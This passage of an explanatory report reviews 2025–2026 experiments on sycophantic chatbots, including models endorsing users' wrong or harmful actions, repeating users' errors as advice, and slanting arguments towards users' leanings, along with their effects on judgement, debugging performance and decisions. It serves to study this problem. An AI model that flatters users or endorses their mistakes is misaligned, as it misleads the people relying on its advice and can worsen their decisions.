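A saver who would have invested £15,000 anyway invests £20,000 after the chatbot's endorsement. If the investment then loses half its value, £2,500 of the loss is due to the chatbot and £7,500 to the saver's own plan. If the chatbot had instead persuaded the saver to cut the investment from £20,000 to £2,500, it would have prevented a loss of £8,750. The extra £5,000 would have produced a gain if the price had risen, so one saver's good or bad luck is weak evidence of whether the chatbot's answer was good.

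A chatbot can't account for the stakes if the user hasn't described them. When Choukhmane and colleagues asked people to describe their finances to an AI, only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. Before giving an opinion on the shares, a chatbot could ask how much of their savings the person plans to invest and when they will need the money.

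## Experiments in which sycophantic AI worsened judgement or performance

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, people who used a sycophantic chatbot became more certain that they were right, less willing to apologise or worse at a technical task than people who used a less agreeable one. Most of these experiments had no group that worked without AI, so they can show that one chatbot did more harm than another, but not that people would have been better off without one. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did include such a group, and its result was more reassuring.

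### How often models endorse what users do

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 language models on 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. Among answers that took a clear position on what the person had done or planned to do, the models endorsed it 87% of the time on average and the human advisers 39% of the time. The rates for individual models ranged from 77% to 94%.

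The paper's summary says that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but this is a gap in percentage points. In the detailed results for these requests, the gap is 48 points, with models endorsing users' actions 87% of the time and people 39%. The models therefore endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did, and a reader who takes the 49% as a ratio will underestimate the difference.

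However, these percentages leave out the answers that took no clear position, which were the majority. Across all answers, based on Cheng and colleagues' counts for each model, the models explicitly endorsed the action about 25% of the time and people about 12%. Two of the models endorsed it about as rarely as people did. The gap was wider for explicit rejections, which made up about 19% of people's answers and about 3% of the models'.

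The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment blamed the writer in every case, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. One writer, for example, had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

The 51% is an estimate of b in the earlier formula, the probability that an adviser agrees with a user who is wrong. The value of the models' approval also depends on a, the probability that they clear a writer who deserves it. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so a coin toss would also have cleared about half the writers. The human figure is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts, and individual readers may well have sided with some of the writers.

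The models responded to 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents. They endorsed the act in 47% of the answers in which they took a clear position. Some models rarely took one, including GPT-5, which did so for only about 8% of the statements. Its 57% endorsement rate is therefore based on a small share of its answers.

These tests ran between March and August 2025. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. It agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on a set of survey questions about language technology, and 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement. In another test, a scripted user repeatedly challenged the model's answers. Its accuracy was 59.6% without special instructions, 81.9% with the accuracy instruction and 8.7% with an instruction to agree.

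The ordinary model was therefore sycophantic, but far less so than when it was instructed to be. Most experiments on sycophancy use chatbots instructed in this way, which may affect people more than the chatbots they normally use.

### Willingness to repair a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people read about a conflict and imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed. In one story, the narrator shared news of a pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. Some participants read a reply that defended the narrator, and the others read one that agreed with the Reddit readers. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

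In the third experiment, people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of GPT-4o to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to regard them as the opposite. Both had to stay polite and could not suggest an apology unless the user asked about one.

The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was in the sycophantic group than in the other group.

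| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, with the tone of the reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Story, with the stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The paper also reports these differences as percentages, such as a 25% increase in feeling in the right after the live chat. Percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1, but the approximate averages can be worked out from them. After the live chat, average willingness to repair was about 4.4 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.9 with the critical one. Both are above the midpoint of 4, so even the sycophantic group leaned slightly towards making amends.

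The critical chatbot is a poor substitute for good advice because, in the live chat, it was told to condemn every user, whatever they had done. The sycophantic chatbot may have hardened people's views, the critical one may have made them doubt themselves, or both may have happened. Nobody independent judged who was at fault, so some of those who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and report that people often took neutral replies as approval. A group that received no reply would have avoided that problem.

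The sycophantic chatbot was more realistic than the critical one. When the researchers gave the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, those models endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the sycophantic chatbot's.

People who say they are willing to apologise don't always do it. The researchers came closest to observing behaviour in the letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of the critical group apologised or admitted fault in these letters, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group. In the story experiments, though, the other person was fictional, so apologising had no consequences for the participant.

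In the first story experiment, some replies had a warm, chatty style and others a machine-like one, but the style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People who thought an AI had written the reply trusted the source less and rated the reply lower, but sycophantic replies influenced both groups about equally.

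A label that reminds users they are talking to a machine may therefore lower their opinion of the advice without reducing its effect. However, sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who considered the source objective. The sycophantic chatbot may also have influenced users by rarely raising the other person's point of view. In the live chats, it mentioned that point of view or asked users to consider it in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the critical version did.

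*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week study of a representative American sample. It found that sycophantic AI gave people immediate emotional support but made interaction with other people feel less satisfying over time. The three-week study is closer to everyday life than a single rating after a chat, but it measured how people felt and doesn't show whether their relationships broke down.

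### Novices debugging machine-learning models

Harm is easier to measure when a task has a score. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two programs, each with four planted errors. One program predicted people's incomes and the other predicted the quality of wine. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of chatbots with programs.

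They scored the repaired programs on new data using F1, which combines the share of a program's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positive cases it finds. An improvement of 0% meant the program did no better than the faulty original, and 100% meant it matched a version with all the planted errors fixed. The average improvement was 49.3% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the highly sycophantic one, which was not significantly different from zero.

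The students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, from −100 (sure it was false) to 100 (sure it was true). Their confidence shifted significantly towards the correct answers only with the less sycophantic chatbot, mainly because they became less sure of their mistaken beliefs. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so the chatbots mostly affected how firmly students held their beliefs. Sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of students who often used chatbots, but a sample of 24 is too small to show how much experience helps.

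Students put mistaken ideas to both chatbots at similar rates and followed both about equally often. But they spent about 47% of their working time overrelying on the highly sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the less sycophantic one. One student asked the highly sycophantic chatbot about a problem that the program didn't have, received irrelevant code and spent several rounds trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. But another student ignored an accurate warning from the less sycophantic chatbot, and later rated the chatbot unreliable because of it.

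Bo and colleagues designed the sycophantic chatbot to be less accurate when a student was mistaken, so a critic could say the experiment shows only that wrong advice is worse than right advice. A hidden model, given the planted errors, checked each question for misconceptions and passed any it found to the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot tended to correct them, while the other had instructions to be sycophantic. In earlier tests on questions containing misconceptions, an AI judge rated the less sycophantic chatbot more accurate in 68% of comparisons and the highly sycophantic one in 23%. On open questions, their accuracy did not differ significantly.

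A chatbot that endorses a student's factual mistakes is inevitably less accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether wrong advice does more harm when it matches the student's own error. A third chatbot that made as many errors as the sycophantic one, but ones unrelated to what the student believed, would have tested this.

The hidden model also gave the less sycophantic chatbot more information than an ordinary chatbot would have. The gap between an ordinary chatbot and the sycophantic one might therefore be smaller than the one the experiment measured. No students worked without a chatbot, so it did not test whether the sycophantic chatbot was worse than no help.

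The way students asked their questions also mattered. The researchers had them first write down their theories about the errors and encouraged them to start from those. In pilot tests, people who simply asked what was wrong with the code had revealed little of what they believed, and the two chatbots had behaved similarly. This fits the earlier suggestion that the saver should ask about the deposit without mentioning the favoured shares.

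### Users' errors that return as advice

A chatbot can also repeat a user's errors back to them without being told to flatter. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied 60 people with little chatbot experience. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, first alone and then again after discussing them with GPT-4o. The researchers compared the top six items with an expert ranking, giving more weight to the highest places. Scores on this kind of measure run from 0 to 1.

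Participants' first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts hadn't selected. People with worse first rankings received worse advice, and the AI recommended more wrong items to those who had started with more. Final rankings tended to be worse when the AI repeated more of a participant's wrong items. After allowing for how much the AI's list and the participant's overlapped overall, the final score was about 0.09 lower if the AI repeated all of the participant's wrong items than if it repeated none.

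Koyuturk and colleagues measured how many errors the AI repeated but did not assign that number at random, so its link to the final ranking is a correlation. Suppose one participant argues hard for a useless item and another mentions it only once. The first is more likely to get the AI to recommend the item, and also more likely to keep it whatever the AI recommends. The participant's stubbornness would then cause both the AI's repetition and the bad final ranking.

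The researchers' measure of advice adds to the problem, because a second model extracted the AI's final recommendation from the whole conversation, and that recommendation could already reflect the participant's arguments. An experimenter could test cause and effect by randomly assigning whether the AI sees the participant's own ranking, another person's ranking or none, and then comparing the final scores.

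The study did randomise which training participants received. After two of the four tasks, everyone watched a video that introduced AI and warned about sycophancy. A second video gave 28 participants general tips on writing prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for agreement, leave their assumptions out of their questions, and ask for criticism and evidence.

The training specific to sycophancy reduced exact copying. The odds that the AI put a wrong item in the same position as the participant did fell by about three-quarters, relative to the change in the group with general tips. But the share of participants' wrong items that the AI repeated somewhere in its list did not change significantly, and final rankings did not improve significantly. On a related measure, the AI's rankings had also followed participants' own more closely at the start in the group with the specific training, so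 some of the improvement may have been a return to a more typical level. Both groups heard the general warning about sycophancy, so the experiment can't show whether that warning helped.

Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that the AI may repeat items partly because they are already in the conversation, and not because it favours agreement. If so, keeping a list out of the conversation may work better than asking the AI to criticise it.

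### More extreme and more certain attitudes

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were of their view, before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views, questioned another's, and had no special instructions for a third. A fourth group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

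The second experiment used GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the experiments, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The group that talked about pets used a chatbot but received no advice on the political question, so it comes close to a no-advice control. This makes the design more informative than a comparison between an agreeable chatbot and a critical one. A question like gun control has no agreed right answer, so someone whose support becomes stronger has not necessarily made a mistake. Greater certainty after a few one-sided messages is more worrying, but the experiments measured it straight after a brief chat and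 can't show how long it lasted.

In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts about the topic and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main cause of the changes in attitude and certainty, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the chat. Similarly, in Batista and Griffiths's number-rule experiment, the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. A developer who removed only the flattery might therefore make a chatbot less enjoyable but not much less misleading. The saver's chatbot, for example, could stop calling the plan bold and still list only the reasons to buy.

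### What users like and what they notice

People often prefer chatbots that correct them less. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants said they were about 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic AI for similar questions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, most people who could choose between response styles also chose the sycophantic one, because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

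Naveed and Fain found a limit to this preference. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Another 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on two emails, a complaint about the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour. Participants found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But the two versions with sycophantic instructions did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary model.

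The accuracy-first version also made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions or to the quality of the finished emails. These results are evidence against the idea that sycophancy always damages performance, but only weak evidence that it does no damage, because each version had only about 50 users in each study. An AI advising on a complaint letter also has fewer chances to endorse a factual mistake than one advising on a faulty program. In the discussions, however, people who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less sure than people who used the ordinary model.

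Users often fail to notice sycophancy. Bo and colleagues report that 17 of their 24 students (71%) did not notice the sycophantic traits that separated the chatbots. Five of those 17 noticed some other difference, such as the tone or the depth of the explanations, while the remaining 12, half of all the students, saw no difference. Some students blamed the poor answers on their own questions.

The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They noticed that the less sycophantic one gave them more alternative ideas, and they felt they had improved their programs more with it. Half of them described everyday chatbots changing their answers to agree with the user. Even so, students evidently did not always recognise this behaviour while working on a difficult task.

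People can mistake agreement for fairness. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. In live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, similar shares of people called the sycophantic chatbot (7%) and the critical one (8%) objective or unbiased without being asked.

Some users recognise the problem. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions among ChatGPT users and found that about 9% expressed serious concerns, including that the chatbot validated harmful thoughts and poor decisions. Others described benefits from validation, including for their mental health. But people who discuss sycophancy online have already noticed it, so we can't tell from their posts how many other users have missed it.

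### Outcomes, from belief to act

The results below range from changes in what people think to changes in what they do. None of the experiments recorded a consequential act outside the study, such as someone withholding a real apology or losing money.

| Type of outcome | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | People felt 1.0 to 2.0 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (Cheng and colleagues) | AI that judged them to be in the wrong |
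| Belief | Political attitudes became more extreme (Rathje and colleagues) | Chat about pets, and a chatbot that disagreed |
| Confidence | People became more certain of their political views (Rathje and colleagues) | Chat about pets, and a chatbot that disagreed |
| Confidence | Students' confidence did not shift towards correct answers (Bo and colleagues) | Less sycophantic chatbot |
| Intention | Willingness to repair a conflict was 0.5 to 1.5 points lower (Cheng and colleagues) | AI that judged them to be in the wrong |
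| Task performance | Programs improved by 4.8% instead of 49.3% (Bo and colleagues) | Less sycophantic chatbot |
| Task performance | Final rankings were worse when the AI repeated more of the user's errors (Koyuturk and colleagues) | Correlation among users of the same model |
| Task performance | Email quality did not differ significantly (Naveed and Fain) | Ordinary and accuracy-first versions |
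| Real act | None recorded; in letters written for the study, 50% apologised or admitted fault instead of 75% (Cheng and colleagues) | AI that judged them to be in the wrong |

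## An experiment in which sycophantic advice drew decisions together

Sycophantic advice brought people's decisions closer together in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, which compared two chatbots with a no-advice control. About 1,500 American adults took part in March 2026.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Each participant made ten decisions, chosen at random from a set of 30. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier study by other economists, so they couldn't pick ones that favoured a particular result. Seven tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Most of the others depended on tastes, values or attitudes to risk. For example, one task asked how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and another asked how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a fund that holds shares. Most tasks could affect participants' pay, typically by up to $3.

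After reading a task, participants pressed one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning, for example towards savings or towards the fund. They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, chat with an ordinary AI first, or chat with a more sycophantic one first. Everyone experienced all three over the ten tasks. The chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes and began with a ready-made message that told the AI which way the participant leaned, which participants could edit. Both versions of the AI ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, but only the more sycophantic one was instructed to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

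To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments for or against the various choices and used another language model to record which ones came up in each chat. The ordinary AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the participant's leaning, and the more sycophantic AI was 59 points more likely. Human assistants who read a sample of chats agreed with the language model's coding 79% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other.

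### What happened to the gap

The main outcome is the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. If a chatbot talks cautious people into saving more and bold people into investing more, the gap widens. The researchers measured the gap in standard deviations of the choices made by people who didn't chat, so that they could combine tasks about dollars, hours and percentages. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations.

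The table shows how each chatbot changed the results compared with no chat, also in standard deviations. The last row concerns how sure participants were that the best choice lay on one side of a fixed point, such as sending the stranger more than $1.50.

| Measure | Ordinary AI | More sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Average error on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
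| Certainty about the decision on those tasks | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the decision on other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Gap in confidence between people with opposite leanings | −0.07 | +0.12 |

The ordinary AI narrowed the gap in choices by about a fifth, as both groups moved toward each other by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the individual changes were often too small to be significant. Only one task, on how much people would pay for coffee, showed even weak evidence of a wider gap.

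Sycophancy did affect people's choices. The more sycophantic AI narrowed the gap significantly less than the ordinary one, and its effect of −0.03 could easily be due to chance. The extra sycophancy cancelled most of the narrowing but didn't push people further apart than they would have been if they had decided alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the effect of the ordinary AI, assuming that it was sycophantic. Of these experts, 82.3% predicted a wider gap, and only 10% predicted a narrowing as large as the actual one. The survey had just asked about sycophancy, which Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge may have made the predictions more extreme. Most of the experts who predicted a narrowing seemed to expect sycophancy to backfire, for example by making people rethink their views. If backfiring explained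 the result, the more sycophantic AI should have narrowed the gap more than the ordinary one did, but it narrowed it less.

### How users could see through the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the result with the model described earlier, in which users subtract the slant they expect from the AI's advice. Call the actual shift towards each user's side k and the expected shift x. Users average the corrected advice with their own first estimate, giving the advice a weight w between 0 and 1. If two users with opposite leanings start a distance D apart, the advice changes the gap between them by

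w × (2(k − x) − D).

Suppose one saver would put 60% of their savings into shares and another would put in 20%, a gap of 40 percentage points. The AI's own estimate of the best figure is 30%, and each saver chooses the point halfway between their original figure and the AI's advice.

| Shift in the AI's advice | Shift the savers expect | What the AI recommends | What the savers choose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
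| 10 | 10 | 40% and 20% | 45% and 25% | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 40% and 20% | 50% and 20% | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 60% and 0% | 55% and 15% | 40 |

In the first row, both savers work back to the AI's real estimate of 30% and move towards it. In the second, they take the advice at face value and end up closer together, though by less than in the first. In the third, the AI is much more sycophantic than they expect and the gap stays the same, roughly as it did with the more sycophantic AI in the experiment. Advice widens the gap in this model only if the shift exceeds what users expect by more than half their original distance, which here is 20 points.

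The model implies that people who underestimate sycophancy should converge less. The researchers see support for this when they compare participants by how often they used AI outside the study. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, they found that the ordinary AI narrowed the gap by 0.26 among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest.

Another possible explanation is that frequent users simply give AI advice more weight, as they also found the chats considerably more useful. The results for the more sycophantic AI fit this explanation better. If infrequent users don't allow for slant, that AI should also have left them further apart than frequent users, but the gap changed by −0.03 in both groups. Frequent users' greater trust would make little difference here, because the useful information and the unexpected slant roughly cancel out. The estimates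 are too imprecise to settle the question, and another comparison supports the researchers' explanation. The more sycophantic AI narrowed the gap by 0.11 among people who use AI for personal advice, who may be used to its agreeableness, but not among those who don't.

The information the AI gave seems to have mattered. The gap narrowed more when the ordinary AI raised a larger share of opposing arguments, stated more checkable facts or, in tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to it. The length of the chat and the number of questions the AI asked made no detectable difference. These are correlations, and participants' own messages influenced what the AI said, so the researchers treat the findings as suggestive.

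### What a smaller gap can hide

People can agree more and still decide worse. Suppose the two savers should each put 20% into shares, but the AI wrongly estimates that 50% is best and tells them so without any slant. The first saver moves from 60% to 55% and the second from 20% to 35%. The gap between them halves, but their average error rises from 20 to 25 percentage points.

A chatbot can also bring people's decisions closer together by suggesting compromises. In one chat the researchers published, a participant who was leaning towards savings told the ordinary AI that a fall in the fund's value would bother them. The AI suggested an 80/20 split, and the participant put $200 of the $1,000 into the fund. In another, the more sycophantic AI suggested an even split to someone leaning towards the fund, who then invested $650. Such suggestions narrow the gap even if the AI has no information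 about which choice is right. They are sensible when the best choice lies in the middle, but someone who should keep a whole house deposit in an insured account would lose money by following one.

The fall in errors is therefore better evidence that the AI helped, but it comes from only seven tasks, and most of the others have no correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also considered whether the chats merely made people's choices more random, which could pull extreme choices inwards. They found some evidence of a similar problem in the three tasks with only two options. When they replaced the choices in those tasks with participants' certainty about which option was better, the overall narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13 but was still significant. Extra randomness would also not explain the greater accuracy.

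An average can also hide a minority who do much worse. Participants moved inwards by about 0.11 standard deviations on average. The average would be the same if everyone moved inwards by that amount or if 90% moved inwards by 0.2 and 10% moved outwards by 0.7. Simulations by Chandra and colleagues produced this kind of split, with some users reaching the truth and others becoming nearly certain of a falsehood. Researchers can't observe how the same person would have decided both with and without the AI, but they could compare how many people in each group made extreme choices.

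Greater certainty is harmless if accuracy rises as much. With the ordinary AI, both rose. With the more sycophantic AI, people became at least as certain, but their errors fell less, by 0.04, and the drop was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences between tasks and participants. People with opposite leanings also grew surer in opposite directions, although their choices did not move apart. Each task ended soon after the decision, so the experiment couldn't show whether this extra confidence would later lead people to seek fewer opinions or commit more money.

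The stakes in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were low and the chats were short, averaging about nine messages, compared with 100 rounds in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. Participants could also earn a small bonus for being engaged and on topic, so they may have read the AI's arguments more carefully than people usually do.

Conlon and Schwardmann reply to the objection that their tasks aren't the kind people worry about. They argue that the tasks include many choices social scientists have studied for decades, and that the experts expected harm in these tasks. This is a good answer to the charge that they chose easy cases, but it doesn't show that the result applies to a long conversation about someone's marriage. They acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects in areas closer to people's identity, such as politics and conflicts between groups.

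They also checked whether the AI behaved unusually well because its instructions mentioned a research study. Removing that mention did not significantly change the share of supporting arguments in its first replies, and neither did removing an instruction to be brief.

### Why other experiments found more harm

Much of the conflict with other experiments comes from what each one compared. Conlon and Schwardmann found that neither chatbot left people further apart than those who decided alone, but the gap was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the other. If they had tested only the two chatbots, they could have reported that sycophancy drives people apart, which would have been true as a comparison between chatbots.

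The same problem affects the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a sycophantic AI with one that told users they were in the wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment with 1,099 people that used a neutral AI for comparison instead. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This makes it more likely that the critical AI caused part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found. But the two studies measured different things, and someone can understand the other person's perspective and still refuse to apologise.

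The neutral comparison also changed the result for self-image. Sycophantic chatbots had inflated it in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, but the researchers who included a neutral AI found no significant effect of this kind over three weeks of regular chats, and no loss of intellectual humility. Some harm remained even with the neutral comparison, since people who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

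Findings also conflict because most test chatbots have exaggerated sycophancy. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found that models instructed to agree or disagree affected political attitudes, but standard models did not. To compare their own chatbots with the market, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading products of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary AI in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the exaggerated version. They found no significant trend since 2024. The comparison covered only first replies about economic decisions, so it doesn't show how easily the models give in when a user pushes back.

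The outcomes also differ, because Conlon and Schwardmann mainly measured what people chose, not their attitudes or intentions. This difference can matter, since the more sycophantic AI in their experiment moved people's confidence apart but not their choices. Measuring only confidence would have made the results look more alarming.

The kind of task may matter most. In many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the AI could do arithmetic or mention a risk the participant had overlooked. For example, when one participant was deciding how much to put into a shared fund, the ordinary AI worked out that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to them, although the group would gain overall. Such facts are useful even if the AI presents them with a slant. In a quarrel between two sisters, by contrast, the AI has only one sister's account. It can add few facts of its own, so its agreement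 is weak evidence that she is right.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, but their experiment was not a strong test of whether the two differ. The narrowing was 0.07 in moral tasks, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.16 in the others. The moral tasks also mostly involved strangers or public policy, so participants had no past behaviour to defend.

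An objective task doesn't guarantee a good result either. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, the default chatbot left most people with the wrong rule and slightly more confidence in it. After the first three numbers, the chatbot chose all the evidence participants saw. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, had a full description of the problem before the chat, so the AI's slanted arguments added to what they already knew. In the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues, a beginner who shared a misconception with the highly sycophantic chatbot was less likely to recognise a bad answer.

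This suggests that an ordinary chatbot is most likely to help when it has relevant facts and the user already has a fair account of the problem. The saver's case may meet only the first condition, because the chatbot has information about share prices but perhaps not about the two-year deadline.

### Whether users want more agreement

If people preferred ever more sycophantic chatbots, companies would have a reason to supply them, and the ordinary AI in this experiment would soon be unlike the chatbots on the market. After each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how useful and enjoyable it had been, and whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. A few participants had their choice carried out. On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic AI 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose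 it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. These effects are tiny, but they are not evidence that people want more sycophancy than they already get.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a preference for sycophantic answers that seems to contradict this, but none of the three chatbots it tested was an ordinary one. After discussing a personal situation with all three, unlabelled, 54.6% of 500 people chose the sycophantic chatbot. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The neutral chatbot was less agreeable than the ones people normally use, because the researchers used a second step to strip out validating language.

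The policy discussions run by Naveed and Fain did include an ordinary model. Its average satisfaction rating was 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.76 for the version that put accuracy first. Making the model more sycophantic did not raise the rating.

These findings are compatible if users like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already provide. They would then rate a chatbot lower if it agreed less, but little or no higher if it agreed more. One reason may be that ordinary models have little room to become more flattering. When Naveed and Fain told the ordinary model that the user really liked a piece of work, its feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference. The figure was 90% for the most sycophantic version and 65% for the version that put accuracy first.

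The subject of the conversation could also explain part of the disagreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to want AI help with complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral ones. People may want validation for its own sake when they describe a painful argument, but they have little use for it when working out a tax bill.

The ratings companies use for training also show a weaker preference for agreement than critics often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human judgements about chatbot answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

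Companies therefore have little commercial reason to make chatbots more sycophantic, but they may have a reason not to make them less so. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the accuracy-first version because it disagreed with them or because of how it worded its disagreement. If the wording was the problem, a company could reduce sycophancy without losing users' approval.

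## How often people carry out the advice they get from AI

In a British trial, about three-quarters of the people who had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot said weeks later that they had followed its advice, but nobody checked whether they had. The figure would probably have been different if the researchers had asked people right after the chat what they intended to do, or had used records of what they did.

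### Intending, reporting and doing

Suppose 100 savers ask a chatbot about putting a house deposit into one company's shares, and it endorses the plan every time. A researcher could use several methods to count the savers who act on the answer. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the counts can differ.

| What the researcher counts | Savers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Say straight after the chat that they intend to buy | 75 |
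| Say three weeks later that they bought | 60 |
| Bought, according to their account records | 50 |
| Would have bought without the chat | 35 |

Savers can state an intention without committing to anything, and they do so while the praise is fresh and before a partner has objected. Asking them later whether they followed the advice excludes many who never placed the order, but savers may misremember or want to please the researcher. Their answers also depend on what they count as following the advice, since someone who bought £200 of shares instead of £20,000 could truthfully say yes. Reports can also be too low, because a saver who has lost money may not want to admit having bought.

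Account records show the date and amount of each transaction, so they are the best evidence where they exist. They showed very low uptake of advice in the German brokerage study described earlier, though its customers hadn't asked for any. Many important acts, such as ending a friendship or putting off a visit to the doctor, leave no record that a researcher can easily check. No study seems to have used records to measure how often people carry out a general chatbot's advice about their own lives.

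Uptake among the 100 savers is 50%, but the chatbot caused only 15 of the 50 purchases, because the other 35 savers would have bought anyway. Estimating that 35 requires a control group that gets no advice.

### What people reported after two to three weeks

The British trial comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes how 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned about one in nine to talk about hobbies or interests, and the rest to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships. They told everyone to treat the AI's advice with caution. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed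 the advice.

Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. GPT-4o also gave the hobby group advice, about two suggestions for every five exchanges, so that group is not a no-advice control. The gap of 16 percentage points shows that people report following advice about problems more often than advice about hobbies, but not how many people acted because of the chatbot. For example, someone who had already decided to walk to work could be told to exercise more, do what they had planned, and report having followed the advice.

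The yes-or-no measure also doesn't show how much of the advice people followed. Participants were more likely to report following the advice if a larger share of the chatbot's messages contained suggestions. The researchers warn that this is only a correlation. One simple explanation is that a person given ten suggestions has ten chances to follow at least one.

People who said straight after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report later that they had. But both answers are self-reports, and someone who remembers saying they would act may feel bound to say they did. Participants were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. This is some evidence that they weren't all just doing what they had already planned, though both findings are correlations.

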